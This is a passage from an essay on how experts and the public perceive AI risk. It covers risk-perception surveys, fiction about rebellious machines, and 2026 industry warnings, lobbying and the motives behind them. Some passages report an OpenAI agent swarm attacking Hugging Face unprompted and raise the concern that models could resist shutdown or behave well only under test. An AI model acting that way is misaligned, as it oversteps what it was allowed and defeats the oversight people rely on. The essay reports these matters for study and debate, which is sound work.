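A fair comparison would ask all participants the same question in the same month, and the question would name an outcome and a date, such as "extinction caused by AI by 2100". The outcome could also be a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Participants would say separately how likely the outcome is, how concerned they feel and where the problem ranks among others, because these measures can diverge widely, as they do in the imaginary country where everybody says 5 percent. Half of each group, chosen at random, would answer in percentages and the other half in the form "1 in X". This would test whether experts are less sensitive to the format than the public, which so far is only a guess.

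The study would also need to report results separately for safety researchers, academics and company staff, and to distinguish companies that build the most advanced models from those that use them. It would need to adjust for sex, age and education. In the Pew data, limiting the comparison to women cut the gap in optimism from 39 points to 24, so researchers who didn't adjust for sex could easily mistake a small difference for an effect of expertise.

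Participants would then estimate the risk again under stated assumptions about how fast AI will progress. LEAP already does this with its experts, and also asks the public to forecast AI's abilities, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If the gap disappeared once both groups assumed the same speed, it would reflect different expectations about how fast AI will progress rather than about how dangerous that progress would be.

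Recruiting enough safety researchers would be the hardest part. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent, a survey needs about 385 people in each group, which is many times the number of safety researchers in Field's sample. The researchers would also have to come from many institutions and include people who left safety research because they stopped believing in the danger.

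## How people picture AI as a hazard: visibility, victims, delay and fiction

People asked about "AI" may picture a chatbot, a lost job or a robot with a gun. Present-day AI harms and catastrophic AI risk differ in how visible they are, whom they would hurt and how soon. The features proposed for hazards that alarm experts more than the public may therefore fit one kind of risk but not the other.

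### Where AI falls on the map of perceived risks

The psychometric paradigm predicts that people will give a new, poorly understood and possibly deadly technology high scores for both dread and unknown risk. In *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction for AI tools that people already use. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards on scales from 1 to 7.

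| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and logins | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI had by far the highest score for unknown risk, but it came fourth for dread and second from last for overall risk. Carbone and colleagues place it in the high-dread, high-unknown part of the map, although its dread score was only slightly above the middle of the scale and lower than malware's.

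Workers who found AI more unfamiliar did not tend to rate it as riskier. The correlation between unknown risk and overall risk was −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Workers who dreaded AI more did tend to rate it as riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, so differences in dread accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in their ratings (0.47² ≈ 0.22).

The questionnaire defined generative AI as software that creates text, images or video, and gave ChatGPT as an example, so few respondents would have been rating the chance of human extinction. The unknown-risk score combines answers about whether the effects are delayed, whether the risk is new, and whether workers and experts understand it. None of the questions covered whether people can observe the harm, so the high score is not evidence that respondents thought the harm was invisible.

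The Basel Risk Norms, the data set behind *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, cover far more hazards, 1,004 in all. One group of 1,506 people each rated how risky 100 items were, and another 2,360 people each rated 20 items on the nine psychometric qualities. Each item therefore received about 150 risk ratings and 47 sets of psychometric ratings. The article names AI and nuclear energy as examples but does not compare their scores, so it is relevant to AI mainly for what it found about the map itself.

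With so many hazards, the map had one main dimension, which resembled dread and had a correlation of 0.82 with perceived risk. The second dimension explained only slightly more of the variation than the third, fourth or fifth. How new or unfamiliar a risk seemed was at least as closely related to the first dimension as to the second. Being unknown may therefore not be a separate source of alarm, which would fit the Italian result.

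The Basel ratings are also dated, since participants finished them on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They saw only a word or two for each item, so those who rated "artificial intelligence" could have pictured a film villain or a chess program.

Researchers have seldom asked about more advanced systems. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that the empirical ones almost never covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most intellectual work. The psychometric evidence therefore mostly concerns AI as a tool, and the prediction that catastrophic AI risk will score high on dread remains largely untested.

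The usefulness of these tools could explain why the Italian workers thought AI strange but not very risky. Gabbiadini (2024) found that people who saw more social value in AI tended to see less social risk in it. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which learning about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power changed how risky people thought it was, even though the benefits had no logical bearing on the risk. Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the 2000s, recalls making the same mistake. He at first expected AI to bring greater benefits than any other technology and felt no anxiety about it.

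### What people can see of the danger

Biased decisions by AI clearly meet the definition of invisibility. Suppose a company's software shortlists 30 percent of the men who apply for a job and 20 percent of equally qualified women. The software rejects 80 of every 100 women, but it would have rejected 70 of them even at the men's rate. A rejected woman cannot tell whether she is one of the other ten. An auditor would need the results for about 290 applicants of each sex to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

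Other present-day harms are easier to see but hard to attribute. A worker knows she has lost her job but may not know whether her employer replaced her with AI or used AI as an excuse to cut costs. A fraud victim learns the money is gone, but not always that the voice on the phone was artificial. When AI agents broke into companies' computers in 2026, investigators had to reconstruct the attacks from electronic records.

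Catastrophic AI risk is invisible in a different way. Nobody can look at an AI model and see whether it would seek power or resist being switched off. Researchers test models and analyse their internal calculations, but a model that behaves well in a test may behave badly elsewhere. The effects of a sudden catastrophe would be impossible to miss, though survivors might argue about the cause. A gradual loss of human control could be much harder to notice.

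However, people can use AI and watch it improve, unlike CFCs or resistant bacteria. They can do so without seeing the danger, and many helpful conversations with a chatbot may reassure them about much more capable systems too.

### Who would be hurt, and when

The next table applies the definition of diffuse and delayed victims to several harms. The entries are judgements about the harms, not poll results.

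| Harm | Could anyone name the victims in advance? | When it would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes, everyone alive at the time | Date disputed, possibly soon after its cause |
| Death of a tenth of humanity | No | Date disputed, possibly soon after its cause |
| Gradual loss of control | Yes, nearly everyone | Over years or decades |
| Job loss | Partly, by occupation | Already happening |
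| Biased decisions | Partly, by group | Already happening |
| Fraud using a cloned voice | No | Already happening, within hours of the call |

Extinction is the least anonymous of these harms because it would kill everyone. People often expect climate change to harm mainly others, but anyone who expects AI to cause human extinction within their lifetime must count themselves among the victims.

The harm from climate change comes long after its cause, because carbon dioxide that people have already emitted will go on warming the planet for centuries. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, lies in the future mainly because nobody has yet built a system capable of causing it. Once such a system exists, the harm might follow within days. In this respect AI is more like a pandemic, which can also begin with little warning.

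Many people expect AI to affect them personally. In the Pew Research Center's 2024 survey, 43 percent of US adults thought AI was more likely to harm than benefit them, though many were probably thinking of their jobs. The German public leaned towards expecting loss of control within ten years, so people do not seem to see that as a distant risk either.

*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025) offers some evidence that people separate these fears. The researchers gave 63 statements to 1,151 adults between July and October 2024 and ran a factor analysis on the answers. Fear that machines would rebel against humans formed a separate factor from fear of losing work to them. Some of this separation was to be expected, because the researchers took the statements from existing questionnaires that already separated the two fears.

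In the same survey, AI users were slightly more anxious about AI than non-users, and more worried about surveillance and about society overlooking AI's risks, so there is little reason to think that using AI calms people. The largest of these differences was 0.29 standard deviations, which means that if the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen user would score higher than a randomly chosen non-user about 58 percent of the time. Using AI may make people more worried, or worried people may follow it more closely.

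### Stories about machines came before the warnings

People imagined machines taking control long before anyone could build a computer. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a society has destroyed its machines for fear that they would evolve and supplant people. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers kill almost the entire human race. The play opened in New York in 1922 and in London in 1923.

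Early specialists knew this tradition. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said people should expect machines to take control eventually, and cited *Erewhon*. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a more detailed warning in *Science* in 1960. He argued that a learning machine could act faster than its operators could understand or stop it, so people must be sure the purpose they give it is the one they really want. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he illustrated the problem with "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a couple wish for money and receive it as compensation for their son's death.

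The statistician I. J. Good added an argument about speed in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design a still better one, which could design another. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that people seldom raised this point outside science fiction. He later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the computer HAL 9000 kills most of a spaceship's crew.

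These specialists gave reasons to take the danger seriously, but they did not introduce the public to the idea, so catastrophic AI risk is a poor example of a hazard that specialists identified first. CFCs are a better example, because nobody had written popular plays about them before Molina and Rowland published their warning. Nuclear power is more like AI, since H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, decades before physicists built one.

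Concern about AI could still have begun with specialists if fiction gave people an image of the danger without convincing them that it was real. People may have become concerned only when specialists explained how a machine could become dangerous without hating anyone. But the specialists disagreed. Arthur Samuel, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, replied to Norbert Wiener in the same journal within months, arguing that machines have no will of their own and only carry out human intentions.

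Concern about present-day harms has more varied origins. Workers have worried about losing their jobs to machines since the Industrial Revolution, without scientists having to alert them. Researchers and journalists uncovered much of the evidence of bias, because finding it takes statistics. Victims can report fraud themselves. The idea that specialists raise the alarm first therefore fits biased decisions better than it fits job loss, fraud or catastrophe.

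### What Americans feared in 2015

Chapman University's *America's Top Fears 2015* (2015) gives some idea of how the public felt before most of the expert warnings. It reports how afraid 1,541 US adults were of 88 things in April 2015. Chapman's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025) covered several of the same subjects. The table shows the share of respondents who were afraid or very afraid.

| Fear | 2015 | 2025 |
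|---|---|---|
| Cyberterrorism | 45% | 56% |
| Pandemic | 34% | 45% |
| Nuclear meltdown | 32% | 43% |
| Global warming | 31% | 49% |
| Robots (2015) or AI (2025) replacing workers | 29% | 49% |
| Trusting AI to do work | 26% | not listed |
| Robots | 24% | not listed |
| AI | 22% | not listed |

In 2015, the share of people who feared AI was about 9 to 12 percentage points lower than the shares who feared pandemics, nuclear meltdowns or global warming. AI ranked about 40th on the list of fears, level with burglary and well below reptiles. More people feared robots replacing workers than feared AI or robots in general. Fear of AI was thus fairly common before most of the warnings, but not especially strong.

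The survey is not a clean baseline, because some respondents may have had well-publicized warnings in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger, in 2014, and the physicist Stephen Hawking had told the BBC later that year that AI could end the human race. Being afraid of something is also different from judging it a risk, since 8.5 percent of the same respondents said they were afraid of zombies.

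Nextgov's *Americans Are More Afraid of Robots Than Death* (2015) based its headline on a gap of two percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The article also reports that personal computers frightened some people so much in the 1980s that others coined the word "computerphobia". That fear largely faded as computers became familiar, because they turned out to be fairly harmless. This gives some reason to expect fear of AI to fade too, but AI may not turn out to be harmless.

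Brookings Institution's *Terrifying technology tops list of American fears* attributes most of these fears to the unknown. Only 19 percent of those surveyed feared "technology I don't understand", which is weak support for that explanation. The three most common technological fears were cyberterrorism, corporate tracking of personal data, and government tracking of personal data. All three involve people misusing technology, which fits Gilbert's theory about intentional threats.

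By 2025, fear of AI replacing workers had risen by 20 points and was about as common as fear of global warming. The increase probably overstates how much the public's view of AI had changed, because the survey wording had changed from robots to AI and many unrelated fears had also risen by around 11 points. General fear of unemployment does not explain most of the increase. It rose only from 24 to 30 percent between 2015 and 2024, while Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024) puts fear of AI replacing workers at 47 percent.

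### Two arguments about fiction

One argument is that fiction alerts people to a danger they have never experienced. Films about rebellious machines should make an AI catastrophe seem more likely because of the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge events as more likely when examples come to mind easily. Such films might also help people understand expert warnings, just as, according to Ungar, the image of a shield helped them understand the ozone layer.

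The opposite argument is that fiction makes real warnings sound fictional. Someone who knows machine rebellion only from *The Terminator*, in which an AI starts a nuclear war and sends a robot assassin back in time, may dismiss a scientist's warning as science fiction. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener feared that asteroid films had this effect. Films about AI may also lead people to look for the wrong signs of danger. People who expect a dangerous machine to be conscious and hateful may find a polite chatbot reassuring.

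Yudkowsky worries that fiction distorts people's estimates, whether it raises or lowers them, and calls this "generalization from fictional evidence". He observes that journalists who mention *The Terminator* know it is invented but treat its plot like a historical case that could happen again. He compares this to anchoring, in which an irrelevant starting point influences a judgement. In one experiment, people watched a wheel stop at 15 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 15 and 45% among those who saw 65, although the participants knew the number was irrelevant.

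A film also needs details, and each one makes its story less probable. If a scenario requires four developments, each with a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is

0.5⁴ ≈ 6 percent

Yet details can make a story more convincing. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations, while another group estimated the probability of a break in relations for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability.

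Fiction could therefore make people overestimate one kind of disaster while underestimating the danger as a whole. Suppose there are ten independent ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, each with a 1 percent chance. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 percent

A person who has seen only one of the ten scenarios in films might put its chance at 3 percent and never think of the others. That estimate would be three times the actual chance of that scenario but only about a third of the overall risk.

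Yudkowsky supports his argument with experiments on numbers and forecasts, not on films about AI. A wheel that stops at 65 pulls people's estimates towards 65, but it is less clear whether a film would raise or lower someone's estimate of the risk from AI. HAL 9000 is a common example of fiction's supposed influence. Uğur and Dursun write that HAL has entrenched fear of AI in the collective consciousness, but their survey did not test this.

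### Whether films and stories change beliefs

Some research suggests that stories about fictional machines reassure people. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues surveyed 379 older adults for *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016) and found that those who could recall more robots from films were less anxious about robots. Those who remembered sympathetic or humanlike robots also had more positive attitudes. In a field experiment by Martina Mara and Markus Appel (2015), people who read a science-fiction story before meeting a humanlike robot found the robot less eerie than other participants did. These studies concern how comfortable people feel around individual robots, not whether they think advanced AI is safe.

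Studies of more threatening fiction suggest the opposite. In a 2018 study of attitudes to "killer robots", Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter found that Americans who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Karim Nader and colleagues (2022) found that Americans who thought AI in entertainment was realistic were more inclined to picture AI as an apocalyptic robot or an emotional partner than as a threat to jobs or a tool for surveillance. Both results are correlations, and people who already fear intelligent machines may choose such films or find them more realistic.

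Research on a climate disaster film comes closer to testing the two arguments. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) shows global warming plunging the northern hemisphere into an ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz found that 83 percent of Americans who had seen it were concerned about global warming, compared with 72 percent of those who had not. Even if the film caused the whole difference, only about a tenth of adults had seen it, so it would have raised concern nationally by about one percentage point:

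0.10 × (83 − 72) ≈ 1.1

Thomas Lowe and colleagues (2006) surveyed British audiences before and after they saw the film, which makes it less likely that the results only reflect worried people choosing to see it. Viewers became more concerned about climate change and other environmental risks, but less likely to believe climate change would cause extreme events. They also had trouble telling the film's science from its fiction. Both arguments about fiction may therefore be partly right, since a film may make people more worried about a hazard in general but more sceptical of the catastrophe it depicts.

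If AI films had the same effect, they would increase concern about AI without making people more likely to believe warnings of extinction. But the comparison is limited, because British audiences in 2004 had heard scientists describe slower, less dramatic warming and could recognise the film's ice age as an exaggeration. People have no agreed forecast for judging a film about AI, and some researchers' warnings are as extreme as the films.

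None of these studies measured how an AI film affects people's response to a real warning. An experiment could randomly assign people to watch a film about an AI takeover or an unrelated film, then give half of each group a researcher's warning to read. The warning should raise estimates of the risk more among people who watched the takeover film if fiction makes the danger easier to imagine, and less if fiction makes warnings sound invented.

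## Commercial promotion of AI and warnings from the people who build it

The companies that sell AI have issued some of the best-known warnings about it. The companies behind earlier hazards that alarmed experts more than the public mostly played down the danger. In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, ran newspaper advertisements describing the ozone theory as unproven. It promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but announced a phase-out only in 1988. Exxon's scientists made fairly accurate forecasts of global warming from the late 1970s, while the company publicly emphasised doubts about climate science for years afterwards.

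DuPont had nothing to gain by agreeing that CFCs destroyed ozone, because the damage did not make CFCs more useful. With AI, the same ability can make a product both valuable and dangerous. A model that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for a thief. A warning about AI is therefore also a claim about how capable the product is, which makes the speaker's motives harder to judge.

### From the 2023 statement to "Pacing the Frontier"

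In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* points out that top researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, but that leaders of AI companies, except Elon Musk, did not. Two months later the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed this statement, which proposed no restrictions.

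Employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. According to The Decoder, they wrote that the leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories did not ask for a pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

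*Pacing the Frontier* (GitHub user akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories as it stood that day, with 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. OpenAI said in its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it.

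By September, Amodei thought the time had come to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

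Amodei proposed three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. The essay also contains a good deal of promotion, beginning with his statement that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

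### Company heads who disagreed

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed towards the right path. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

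Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, rejected the warnings. Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’* reports that he put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero and called it irresponsible to scare people. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought competition would make AI safer. Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown* reports his argument that companies risk large liabilities if their models cause harm, and that those neglecting safety will fall behind. Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block supported outside evaluation but opposed limits negotiated by the leading companies. President Trump called the idea of an AI catastrophe a "hoax".

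Commercial interests explain some of this split. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if companies trained fewer models, so Huang's reassurance deserves the same suspicion as a rival's warning. But commercial interests don't explain all of it, because Meta and Musk's xAI were both behind the leading AI companies and their heads took opposite sides.

### Lobbying and election money

Lobbying reports give some idea of what companies want from governments when they are not addressing the public. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) cites company filings for July to September 2026 that show spending of $2.15 million by Nvidia, $2.11 million by Anthropic and $1.53 million by OpenAI. Each was a company record. These amounts add up to less than the article's headline figure, which comes from a watchdog group. Meta spent $5.9 million, slightly more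 than the other three combined, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Meta also has social networks to defend, so the totals do not show how much any company spent lobbying on AI safety.

Anthropic lobbied on export controls for AI chips, children's online safety and electricity costs. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied on subjects including copyright, safety oversight, cybersecurity tests and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Companies would probably need such protection to coordinate a slowdown, but it could also help them avoid competing.

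Much more money went into elections. Arab48 (2026), relaying an investigation by The Intercept, reports that two networks of political committees spent $50.7 million in the 2026 congressional primaries and about $8.5 million before the general election. OpenAI's president and investors in the company backed Leading the Future, which favours lighter regulation. People linked to Anthropic supported Public First, which favours stricter rules, and Amodei gave it $1 million. In one New York district, spending for or against Alex Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI, totalled $21.3 million.

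People connected with OpenAI were funding opponents of strict rules while its chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed pacing. This is a reason not to treat a company's public statements as its whole position, though it doesn't prove that Altman was insincere, since he and OpenAI's president may disagree.

### Why a company might warn about its own product

Critics and supporters have offered three main explanations for these warnings, and each leads to different expectations about how the companies will behave.

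| Explanation | Expected conduct |
|---|---|
| Marketing that exaggerates AI's power | Vague warnings, often near a launch or share sale, with little sacrifice of revenue |
| A bid for rules that favour incumbents | Support for rules that burden rivals more, and opposition to rules that burden the company itself |
| Sincere concern, shown by its cost | Pauses, lost sales and disclosures that the company would otherwise avoid |

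A warning that costs the speaker something is better evidence of belief than a free one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a company's leaders privately believe their product could cause a catastrophe. Leaders who believe it will warn the public 90 percent of the time. If warnings are good for business, leaders who don't believe it might still warn 70 percent of the time. After hearing a warning, the observer should raise the 20 percent only slightly:

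0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 24 percent

If warning is expensive, so that only 10 percent of the unbelievers would do it, the result is very different:

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69 percent

Both figures are about what the leaders believe, and people can make sacrifices for a mistaken belief. Judging whether the danger is real requires looking at the leaders' evidence.

### Marketing

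The linguist Emily Bender argued in 2023 that talk of doom helps AI companies by making them seem more powerful than they are, according to techyes' *Ai industry pause open letter societal harms*. Amodei's writing gives her argument some support. In a January 2026 essay, he used the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" 12 times, by Quartz's count, to describe a threat. An investor could read the same phrase as describing an extremely valuable product.

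The timing of Amodei's September essay also fits a commercial motive. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a public share offering. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the company was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but not worried enough to delay the offering. However, a company that raises money almost continuously can hardly publish a warning when it isn't raising money, so the timing is weak evidence of a commercial motive.

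The stock market's reaction is harder to reconcile with Bender's argument. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), several major AI stocks fell 4 to 8 percent after the essay appeared, while the security company CrowdStrike rose nearly 14 percent. If investors had taken the warning mainly as news that AI was more powerful than they had thought, AI stocks should have risen. But Anthropic's shares were not yet on the market, and investors could have expected the company to gain from a slowdown that hurt its suppliers.

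A company can also make AI sound powerful without frightening anyone. *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huang, who dismisses the idea of an AI catastrophe, led a push to rename AI "super intelligence". Hype alone does not explain why some companies choose alarming claims over purely flattering ones.

Warnings may instead advertise a company's caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his November follow-up, Amodei (2026) wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that such practices sometimes attract customers too. A company can market itself this way without exaggerating the danger, so the marketing could coexist with sincere concern.

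### Rules that favour incumbents

A rule with a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. A $20 million annual audit would take 40 percent of revenue at a start-up that earns $50 million a year, but 0.04 percent at a company that earns $50 billion. Legislators can avoid this by exempting small companies. California's 2025 AI safety law, which Anthropic supported, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

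Such exemptions do not protect large rivals that are trying to catch up. Karpf argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, because the government would make others adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. A limit on the rate of progress could also preserve the companies' current ranking. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would not require developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage". If so, he gives up little by calling for one, and the call is poor evidence of his sincerity.

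Anthropic's position on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, has also attracted suspicion because such models compete with the ones it sells. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic did not sign an industry letter supporting open models in July. Days later the company said it had never advocated a ban, but called for a crackdown on "distillation", in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. Such a crackdown could protect both national security and Anthropic's profits.

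Huang more specifically accused companies calling for a slowdown of asking for relief from existing laws. The part about antitrust has some basis, since Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. But his November essay contradicts the part about liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him opposing any weakening of companies' liability for harm and saying that following an AI law should not shield them from it. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company seeking only light, uniform rules would have asked for the opposite. It remains to be seen whether Anthropic will maintain these positions when a bill is close to passing.

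### Pauses, delays and other costs

Anthropic finished training its first chatbot in the summer of 2022 but held it back, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Whatever its motives, Anthropic gave up the chance to be first. Amodei says the company has given up revenue or part of its lead many times since then. Mowshowitz, a writer who wants much stronger measures, agrees that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that puts it at a disadvantage.

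Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. A pause would have been costly, and Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped the promise and would not pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors.

Altman said the attack on Hugging Face forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a further two-week pause in one kind of training. The company began releasing its new flagship model on 3 September. These pauses had a cost, but a company that had just attacked another company's computers would have had legal and commercial reasons to stop even without any concern about extinction.

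Delays are ambiguous for the same reason. Meta postponed its Muse AI products over safety and security concerns while Zuckerberg was arguing against a slowdown. Withholding a model can even be good publicity. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might misuse it. Critics accused the company of seeking attention. It released the full model nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

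Continuing to race does not prove that the warnings are false either. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race, while a company that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each company gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both slowed down. A sincerely worried company would therefore keep racing and ask for an agreement, but so would a cynical leading company that hoped to freeze its advantage. The sincere company should be more willing to reduce the danger at its own expense when it can do so without waiting for its rivals.

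Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators is such a case, and by November they had started work. Karpf doubts this will restrain the company much. He asks who will pay the evaluators, and predicts that they will either take jobs in the industry or lack the resources to challenge it. Bank supervisors have power because the law requires banks to admit them, whereas Anthropic could withdraw its invitation.

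Some employees have more clearly put their own money at risk. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested. These two warnings are hard to explain as marketing or as bids for favourable regulation. But employees who leave in protest are likely to be the most worried, so their sincerity is weak evidence of what a typical colleague thinks.

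The evidence fits mixed motives better than any single motive. Anthropic has made some sacrifices, abandoned a promise that might have required larger ones, and proposed a slowdown that would probably leave it in a strong position. Warnings from people who give up money to speak are stronger evidence of sincere belief, and warnings from academics such as Bengio are harder to explain as marketing.

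### Whether audiences believe them

Experiments on persuasion suggest that speakers are more convincing when they seem to argue against their own interests. In a 1966 study by Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams, a convicted criminal persuaded few readers when he argued for weaker courts, but was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones. Warnings from AI companies should therefore be unusually convincing to people who think the warnings go against the companies' interests, but not to people who think fear helps sell AI.

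Polls show that many people worry about AI and distrust the companies that build it. YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) from 16 to 18 September 2026, days after Amodei's essay. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Respondents tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly by themselves. Arab48 reports that in a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate backed by AI-linked political committees.

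Neither poll shows that the warnings caused the worry. Americans were already more concerned than excited about AI in 2024, and the attack on Hugging Face could have alarmed people without any warnings from chief executives. The polls also don't show whether people trust companies that warn about AI more than companies that reassure them. Coxon's post attracted more than 100 million views, but that does not mean that 100 million people saw it or that those who did agreed with it.

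None of this evidence isolates the effect of hearing a warning from someone who builds AI. An experiment could do so by showing participants the same warning, randomly attributed to the head of an AI company, a university researcher or an employee who had resigned, and showing another group no warning. Some participants would also learn that the company was about to sell shares. If that information made the company head's warning less effective but didn't change the effect of the researcher's, suspicion of marketing would be the likely reason.

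### Why some people keep quiet

The public may also hear too few warnings. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) report ten studies of 5,342 people, many of whom were reluctant to warn of large but unlikely disasters. These participants expected to be called alarmist and blamed for wasting society's resources if nothing happened. The pattern appeared in American and Chinese samples, for natural, technological and financial risks, and among AI researchers, local policymakers and legal experts.

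If a disaster has a 2 percent chance of killing a million people, the expected toll is 20,000 deaths, which could justify considerable precautions. Yet someone who warns about it has a 98 percent chance of seeing nothing happen and looking mistaken. Successful precautions raise that chance further, because they prevent the disaster that would have vindicated the warning.

People were more reluctant to warn others when they would be the only one doing so and when the risk was speculative, with no objective evidence. Catastrophic AI risk has largely been speculative in this way, so silence from AI researchers is weak evidence that they feel safe. A joint letter spreads the blame, and Caviola and colleagues also propose anonymous warning systems. Almost a quarter of the first-day signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" withheld their names, even though OpenAI and the head of Anthropic supported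 the letter. They may have feared for their reputations or wanted to avoid attention from journalists or future employers.

Fear of looking foolish discourages people from exaggerating the risks of AI, even when they have a commercial incentive to do so. The studies do not show whether the fear or the incentive is stronger for a chief executive, who may gain from a warning in ways that an ordinary researcher does not. The fear should also be weaker in people who think a catastrophe is likely, because they do not expect to be wrong.

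### The atomic scientists of 1945

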